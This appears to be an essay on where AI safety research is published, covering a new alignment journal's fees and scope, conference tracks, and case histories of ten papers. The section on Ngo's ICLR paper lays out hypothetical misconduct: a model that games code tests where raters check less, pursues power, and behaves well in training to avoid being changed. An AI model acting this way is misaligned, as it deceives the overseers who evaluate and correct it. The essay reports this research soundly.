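A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, or $1,500 with the abstract. These rates reward care more than speed, since a reviewer who takes three extra weeks to make the review excellent loses $300 in bonuses but gains $500.

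The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce. A small journal can probably afford this, but at TMLR's 2024 output of 908 papers it would come to about $2.7 million a year, even if reviewing the rejected papers cost nothing.

Payment has other problems. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept it. They can direct the money to a charity, but that is a weaker incentive. Editors decide which reviews are excellent, so they might favour their friends. At ODYSSEY, which paid $200 to $400 for a useful review, the first reports arrived promptly but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference, perhaps because they had already earned their fee or because they no longer had a conference deadline.

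The payments may also attract reviews written by AI. Unlike the NeurIPS position paper track, the journal planned to let authors and reviewers use language models freely while holding them responsible for the result. A reviewer could earn several hundred dollars, plus the full speed bonus, for a few minutes' work. Publishing reviewers' names and paying more for better reviews should discourage this, but only if editors can recognise a superficial review. Riedel expects the editors to reject low-quality submissions by hand at first, and to need automated tools only as the journal grows.

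### What the editors reject without review

The journal lists seven common kinds of paper that it declines without review.

| Rejected without review | What could save the paper |
|---|---|
| Interpretability results that report what is inside a model | A formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Evaluations of what models can do or tend to do | A theoretical or conceptual advance |
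| Benchmarks and datasets | No exception given |
| Training techniques judged mainly by performance | A principled basis |
| Attacks and defences | Engagement with theory |
| Research agendas and position essays | A strong technical or conceptual contribution |
| Surveys | Deep synthesis |

It is also unlikely, for now, to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, the ethics and governance of AI, or security engineering.

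These rules exclude a large share of the people who work on AI safety. Someone who measures whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, or tests whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, would need to offer a theory as well as a measurement. So would most researchers who study how particular networks work internally. Governance researchers have to publish elsewhere, however good their arguments are. Even a paper by Kulveit, a senior editor, on how humanity could gradually lose influence to AI might be excluded if the editors classed it as societal impact.

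Agenda essays, which are often the start of long-horizon research, are a harder case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, solved none of the problems it set out. An editor might or might not consider it a strong conceptual contribution, and an unknown author with a similar paper would have more reason to worry about rejection. The position paper tracks are safer for a paper whose main point is that the field should work on a new problem.

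The restrictions are defensible for a new journal with eight senior editors, because the board may have nobody qualified to judge a paper on, for example, liability law. Many of the excluded papers could also be published elsewhere. Papers on benchmarks suit the Evaluations & Datasets track at NeurIPS, and those on attacks suit SaTML.

### Objections

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs a journal when it has a forum. The founders of the Alignment Forum considered that question years ago and chose a website because they expected faster and more comprehensive review. In a discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal on the forum, one commenter with several physics papers said the only useful feedback they had ever received from peer review was a typo correction. Another worry is that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention.

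The organisers reply that scrutiny on forums is very uneven. A popular post may get plenty, while a difficult proof by an unknown author may get none, since nobody is obliged to read it. This argument is persuasive for the mathematical work the journal prefers, because checking a 40-page proof takes days and brings a forum commenter almost no reward. It is less persuasive for a short argument on a topic people already care about. Authors must post a preprint anyway, so they can have the forum discussion first and send the journal a better paper.

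Insularity is a more serious problem. One commenter thought the style of the managing editors' first announcement would feel familiar only to readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and the editors agreed to write more conventionally. Reviewers also see the authors' names, and the field is small enough that many reviewers know the authors personally. Several board members and advisers work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose systems some papers will discuss.

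The journal has some safeguards against bias. Its editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, it plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, and an adviser can act as ombudsman for complaints against editors. When a commenter asked about money from AI companies, one organiser replied that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, though the journal might consider personal donations from the companies' employees. These safeguards would not stop a group of friendly reviewers from approving a paper that outsiders would find weak, but the published summaries should make that easier to notice.

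The organisers also seem willing to change their minds. A commenter who asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy was told that even a slight impression of softness could damage a new technical journal. The journal has since appointed Lazar and listed moral philosophy among its subjects. Very speculative work would still have to be precise enough that someone could show it is wrong.

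Authors also have to consider their careers. Publication in the journal is archival, and few hiring committees will have heard of it. The organisers plan to provide the permanent identifiers that databases require, and to give awards to the best papers. But databases can take years to list a journal, as they did with TMLR. Choosing the Alignment Journal is a risk for a doctoral student in machine learning who could get the same theorem into a main track, and less of a risk for a mathematician or an independent researcher.

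Finally, review may be too slow for AI research. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, whereas TMLR typically took about three months in 2024 just to reach a decision. Because first reviews are due in four weeks, publishing within a month would require most reviewers to finish early and most papers to need little revision. The initial shortage of reviewers suggests that finding them could add to the delay, though the journal had only just opened. Delay probably matters less here than elsewhere, because the preprint is already public and a theorem that doesn't depend on any particular model won't be out of date when the next model is released.

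### Alignment tracks at conferences

AAAI, a long-established conference covering all of artificial intelligence, ran a special track on AI alignment in 2025 and 2026. Accepted papers appear in its proceedings, so the track is another specialised option for authors who need a conference publication. ICML and NeurIPS instead treat safety as one subject area within their main tracks.

A separate track makes a paper more likely to reach reviewers who understand the problem, and it can take the empirical studies that the Alignment Journal turns away. It doesn't help with timing, since AAAI has one deadline a year. It also changes what the papers are about more than what kind of work they report, because a new training method with good results is as welcome there as in any main track. The organisers of the Alignment Journal considered starting their own conference but decided against it, partly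 because running an event would take time away from reviewing. They may add one later.

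## Where argument-driven and long-horizon safety papers were published

Counts of accepted papers leave out work that never reached a venue. Another way to test the reforms is to start with well-known papers and check where, if anywhere, they were published. The ten papers below are arguments, research agendas or surveys related to the risks of advanced AI. All but the two from 2026 have been influential.

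### Ten papers and where they ended up

Two of the papers came out before the reforms. Amodei, Olah and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a preprint in June 2016. Hubinger and colleagues posted *Risks from Learned Optimization* in June 2019, along with a version for the Alignment Forum. Neither paper later appeared at a conference or in a journal, but both became standard references.

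TMLR published three later papers, all long surveys. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reviewed the limits of RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings. Anwar and colleagues (2024) set out 18 challenges in making language models safe, with more than 200 research questions. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) surveyed open problems in mechanistic interpretability.

ICML accepted three of the ten papers as position papers. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) proposed using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to handle conflicting human feedback. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about the gradual loss of human influence, and Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026) wrote about competing ideas of alignment. ICLR accepted one paper, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, to its main track. The last of the ten, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, was under review at the Alignment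 Journal when the journal opened to everyone in October 2026.

| Paper | Preprint | Venue | Type | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | June 2016 | None | Argument (agenda) | – |
| Risks from Learned Optimization | June 2019 | None | Argument | – |
| The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective | August 2022 | ICLR 2024, main track | Argument | 20 months |
| Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF | July 2023 | TMLR, 2023 | Synthesis | Under 6 months |
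| Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models | April 2024 | TMLR, 2024 | Synthesis | Under 9 months |
| Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment | April 2024 | ICML 2024, position paper | Argument | 3 months |
| Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability | January 2025 | TMLR, 2025 | Synthesis | Under 12 months |
| Gradual Disempowerment | January 2025 | ICML 2025, position paper | Argument | Under 6 months |
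| "AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities | – | ICML 2026, position paper | Argument | – |
| Superalignment Anti-Literature Review | – | Alignment Journal, under review | Synthesis | – |

The delays run from the preprint to the conference or, for TMLR, to the end of the publication year, so the TMLR figures are upper limits. The delay for Conitzer and colleagues understates how long review took, because they must have submitted their paper by ICML's deadline of 1 February 2024, more than two months before they posted the preprint.

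The clearest change is for research agendas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had no obvious venue in 2016, but in 2023 TMLR published a paper with a similar purpose, Casper and colleagues' survey of problems with RLHF. TMLR does not list position papers among the types it accepts, so authors have had to present such work as surveys. A survey can still contain a good deal of argument. Casper and colleagues had to reason about which problems better methods might solve and which were fundamental to RLHF. They considered it a fundamental problem, for example, that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree.

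Conitzer and colleagues took up the same problem and wanted developers to draw on social choice theory when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Their paper recommended a direction for research, which suited ICML's new track. Suppose three people rank a model's possible answers. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever answer the developer picks, a majority would have preferred another. Social choice theorists have long studied such conflicts.

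Kulveit and colleagues had to adapt their argument more for ICML. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system ever rebelled. The preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment*, was much longer than ICML's eight-page limit. The ICML version is titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in keeping with ICML's rule that a title must state the position. The dblp database lists it as a poster, not as one of the 12 talks.

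These cases don't prove that the reforms made the difference. Safety research also became far more common at the main conferences over the same period, so reviewers in 2024 had probably read more of it than reviewers in 2019. Without TMLR, the three surveys could have gone to JMLR or a journal that specialises in surveys, although publication would probably have taken longer. And ICLR published the paper most similar to the one by Hubinger and colleagues without using any new route.

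### From a forum post to ICLR

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) began as a forum post on 11 August 2022. Ngo wanted to explain the case for worrying about misaligned AI to people who already knew machine learning. Lawrence Chan of UC Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford and Mila became his co-authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR in May 2024.

The argument has three main steps, beginning with reward hacking by a model that understands how people evaluate it. Suppose a company trains a model to write code and rewards it whenever a human rater approves the result. On hard tasks, the model's honest attempts work 60% of the time. It could also write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, which raters notice only 20% of the time. Cheating is then approved 80% of the time, so training encourages it. If raters caught half the cheating,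 honest work would be approved more often on average, but a model that could tell which answers they checked carefully could still cheat on the rest.

The next step is that training may give a model goals of its own that it keeps pursuing in new situations. A model that learned to value approval, for instance, might seek it in ways its developers never intended. The last step is that many goals are easier to achieve if the model has more resources and isn't switched off. A model with such goals would therefore have reason to gain power, and to behave well during training to avoid being changed. Developers could then mistake it for an aligned model and deploy it.

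The step about goals is the easiest to dispute. A critic can accept that models exploit raters' mistakes while doubting that they form goals general enough to lead to power-seeking. Little direct evidence was available in 2022, partly because the argument was about systems more capable than any that existed.

ICML rejected the paper in 2023, a year before opening its position paper track. By Ngo's account, ICML acknowledged that it allowed position papers but objected that the paper's main concerns were too "speculative" and called it "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". This is one side of the story, but it is unusually direct evidence that a main track could reject an argument for lacking technical results even when its rules permitted position papers. The objection would have been hard to satisfy, because no experiment in 2023 could establish how a much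 more capable system would behave.

ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) for its next conference. The abstract still called it a position paper, so reviewers at one main track had accepted roughly what those at another had refused about a year earlier. Luck may have played a part, since conference decisions are noisy. The paper may also have seemed less speculative after a year in which language models improved quickly and more people started to discuss their risks.

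*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) does not seem to have changed much in peer review. The preprint's submission history lists the size of each version.

| Version | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 August 2022 | 48 KB |
| 3 | 16 December 2022 | 74 KB |
| 4 | 22 February 2023 | 267 KB |
| 5 | 1 September 2023 | 279 KB |
| 6 | 19 March 2024 | 276 KB |
| 8 | 4 May 2025 | 282 KB |

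File size is a crude measure, because one figure can take up more space than several pages of text. But the largest jump came before ICML's decision, and the version posted after acceptance was slightly smaller than the one posted just before ICLR's September 2023 deadline. Reviewers may have asked for corrections that hardly affected the size, but they probably did not ask for much new evidence.

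The wording became more cautious between the forum post and the ICLR version. On the forum, Ngo wrote that without substantial action such systems "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for people. In the ICLR version, Ngo and his coauthors argue that systems "could learn" to act deceptively if developers train them like today's most capable models. But the September 2023 preprint already used similarly cautious language, so the change came before ICLR's reviewers saw the paper. Comments on earlier drafts may have prompted it, or Ngo and his coauthors may have expected reviewers to object to the stronger claim.

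Two further versions, posted in 2025, take account of newer evidence that is not in the ICLR version.

### What acceptance added

All eight papers with a known preprint date were public before any venue published them, and some had already circulated widely, so we need to ask what acceptance added to papers people could already read.

Peer review may have led to corrections. The paper by Ngo and colleagues offers little evidence of this, but it is only one paper. ICLR and TMLR publish their reviews, so someone could compare the preprints with the final versions and check which changes reviewers requested. Nobody appears to have done this for safety papers. The comparison would be particularly useful for the TMLR surveys, because a survey of hundreds of papers is likely to describe some of them wrongly.

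Acceptance may also bring readers from outside the safety community. One contributor to *Publish or perish*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, writes for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets. They said that reviewed work had required them to think more clearly and gave outsiders something to build on. They conceded the extra burden was high and recommended starting with preprints, which bring many of the same benefits. A sceptic can reply that a blog post without the community's jargon could reach just as many machine learning researchers in far less time.

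Researchers have cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thousands of times although no venue published it, which suggests that a safety paper can be influential without formal publication. But several of its authors worked at Google or OpenAI. A doctoral student with an equally good agenda could not have counted on the same attention, and would have gained more from a poster at ICML.

Peer review also matters to some readers. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the Alignment Journal's organisers, notes that people who explain AI risks to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed research, and that a workshop paper is not usually enough. A journalist or civil servant who cannot judge an argument about deceptive AI may reasonably want to know whether anyone independent has checked it. Reviewers can catch obvious mistakes and make authors discuss objections, though they can't show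 that the argument is true.

The case for career credit is stronger, at least for students. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave its authors a well-known preprint but no conference publication, whereas Chan could add an ICLR paper to his CV. Large surveys bring most of their authors less credit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* has more than 30 authors, and a hiring committee will probably give most of the credit to the few who led the work.

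These ten papers are a poor sample for measuring the effects of the reforms, because they are mostly famous and their authors needed a venue less than most people do. The reforms may have mattered more for good arguments that few people noticed, but those papers are hard to find for the same reason. A better test would compare little-known preprints from the same year that a venue accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

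A survey of safety researchers would also help, but nobody appears to have done one. The organisers of ILIAD, the group for mathematical alignment research, came closest in 2025, when they asked readers what kept alignment researchers from submitting their best ideas to journals and conferences or posting them on the Alignment Forum. Respondents mostly asked about links to public comments and whether their own papers would be in scope.

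### Where safety research appears

The best recent data come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It mainly examined whether safety researchers address harm to Black communities, and found that none of the safety papers named such a community in its abstract. It also found that safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

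By this count, safety researchers could publish at large conferences without waiting for special tracks. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 97.1% appeared at general machine learning or language technology conferences and 63 at the three conferences on ethics and society. Published safety work therefore already reaches people who build AI systems but rarely appears where ethics researchers gather.

The increase was mostly in experimental subjects, however.

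| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (testing models with deliberate attacks) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that are hard for people to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
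| Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting | 27 | 1.2% |

Almost 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. The other 6%, about 135 papers in six years, would normally include any paper that consists only of argument, along with pure theory and some studies of human participants. Argument-driven safety papers are therefore rare at these conferences, although safety papers in general are no longer rare.

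The exact figures depend on the definitions. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which is broader in places than narrow safety as defined here because it includes red-teaming and much of interpretability. Each paper was also assigned only one main subject, so a study of deception that relied on red-teaming could be left out of one of the smaller groups. When a second language model repeated part of the classification, the two sets of labels agreed well on which papers to consider but less well on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper.

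Silva describes the collection as main-track papers, but it seems to include ICML's position papers. It has 3,330 papers for ICML 2025, and the main track and position papers together come to 3,333. Its NeurIPS total for the same year, 5,286, is close to the main-track figure alone. If the ICML position papers are included, the reforms may account for some of the small amount of argument-driven work in the data.

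No study seems to cover conferences, journals, preprints, company websites and forums together. Each available review leaves out a large part of the field.

- Silva's data do not include journals, so the three TMLR surveys are missing.
- *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 12 conferences, including SaTML. It leaves out preprints because they have not been through peer review and may not represent who takes part in the field.
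- *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed research. It warns that safety work often appears first as a preprint and that important contributions may therefore be missing.
- *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* takes the opposite approach. Its authors went through the year's alignment preprints and all posts on the Alignment Forum, and organised about 800 links. They spent only around two hours on each entry.

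Adding the results together would count some papers more than once. Ngo and colleagues' paper, for instance, was a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper, and would count three times. The reviews also don't show what share of forum posts later became papers. Finding out would require tracking a sample of posts for several years, as the table above does for ten papers.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the field moves too quickly for traditional peer-reviewed publication, which is one reason so much safety work stays outside journals and conferences. Experiments are fast, competition is fierce, and outsiders often cannot study the most capable models. David Krueger, an academic safety researcher, told Transformer that many people feel they have to join a company to work on those models.

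This explains why a company team would post an experiment on its own website. It explains less about conceptual work, which doesn't require access to a model and shouldn't go out of date when a new one is released. Researchers doing conceptual work could wait several months for a decision. They seem to have stayed on the forums mainly because few reviewers knew their subject and few venues wanted this kind of paper.

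### Long-horizon programmes

In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organisers of ILIAD also complained that conceptual, abstract and long-term alignment research still lacked a suitable academic journal or conference. Much of the early work had appeared on forums or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began studying alignment long before most academics. As more safety research moved to conferences, it focused more on near-term problems that people could study by experiment.

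ILIAD therefore started its own conference proceedings. About 120 people attended the first meeting, in August and September 2024, and the proceedings contained nine workshop papers. The proceedings took more than eight months to appear, longer than NeurIPS takes to reach a decision. The organisers had assigned each author two randomly chosen papers to review, so authors often had to judge work outside their expertise. For the 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, the organisers aimed to finish the proceedings within two months.

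Their rule was to accept worthwhile papers that no other venue could review substantially better. This excluded almost all interpretability research, which already had suitable venues, and let in taxonomies and interdisciplinary work. The proceedings are non-archival, so a paper there earns less formal credit.

One ODYSSEY paper shows how long this kind of research can take. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, according to which an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it received any information. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying looks like a pure loss, so an ordinary agent refuses. That agent would have done better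 to rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so in this case it has no reason to do so.

Researchers wanted to know when this holds in general. According to the abstract of Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper, the first published proofs came in 2025, 16 years after Dai's proposal, and relied on strong assumptions. Demski instead defined what makes a decision problem fair and proved that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. He also gave conditions under which that trust is justified.

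The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, wrote that the definition of fairness might be the more important contribution. He warned that the new assumptions were strong too, and that people looking for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. A main-track reviewer could have used the same observations to reject the paper for low significance.

Other long programmes have published more through existing venues, usually by turning part of the work into a conventional paper. In 2016, MIRI researchers posted *Logical Induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. They presented a shorter version the next year at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Levinstein and Soares published a related paper on decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Philosophers and theoretical computer scientists therefore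 reviewed some of this work before machine learning conferences changed their rules.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme looks for mathematical guarantees about how safely an agent can learn. Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced one of its central ideas, infra-Bayesianism, on the Alignment Forum in 2020. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents whose possible models of the world may all be wrong. In 2025 they published a theorem from this work at the Conference on Learning Theory, a long-established specialist meeting, where reviewers could judge the theorem without accepting the alignment programme that motivated it.

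The Alignment Research Center's paper on heuristic arguments, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, seems to have remained a preprint. But in 2025 ICLR's main track published a study by Wu and Hilton, from the same centre, on estimating the chance that a language model will produce a very rare output. This matters for safety because a model might behave dangerously too rarely for ordinary testing to catch it. The study compared methods experimentally, so it was much easier for a conference to assess than the earlier paper's list of properties for a theory that had not yet been found.

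At least one long research programme has published work in TMLR. Researchers at Timaeus, a non-profit group, use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks change during training. Hoogland and colleagues posted one such study in February 2024, and TMLR published it in 2025. It too reported experiments on existing models, so its publication doesn't show that TMLR would accept the theory's more speculative claims about alignment.

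The position paper tracks appear to have attracted little work from these programmes. None of the 73 ICML titles from 2025 mentions decision theory or agent foundations. Abstract theory can still be published there, however. In 2026 ICML accepted a position paper in which Herrmann and Schmidhuber define "interestingness" as how much better a learner will later be able to compress its data. They connect the theory to a recommendation that researchers build models that can assess their own potential for insight. Researchers in agent foundations could try the same approach, although they would have only eight pages for both the theory and the recommendation.
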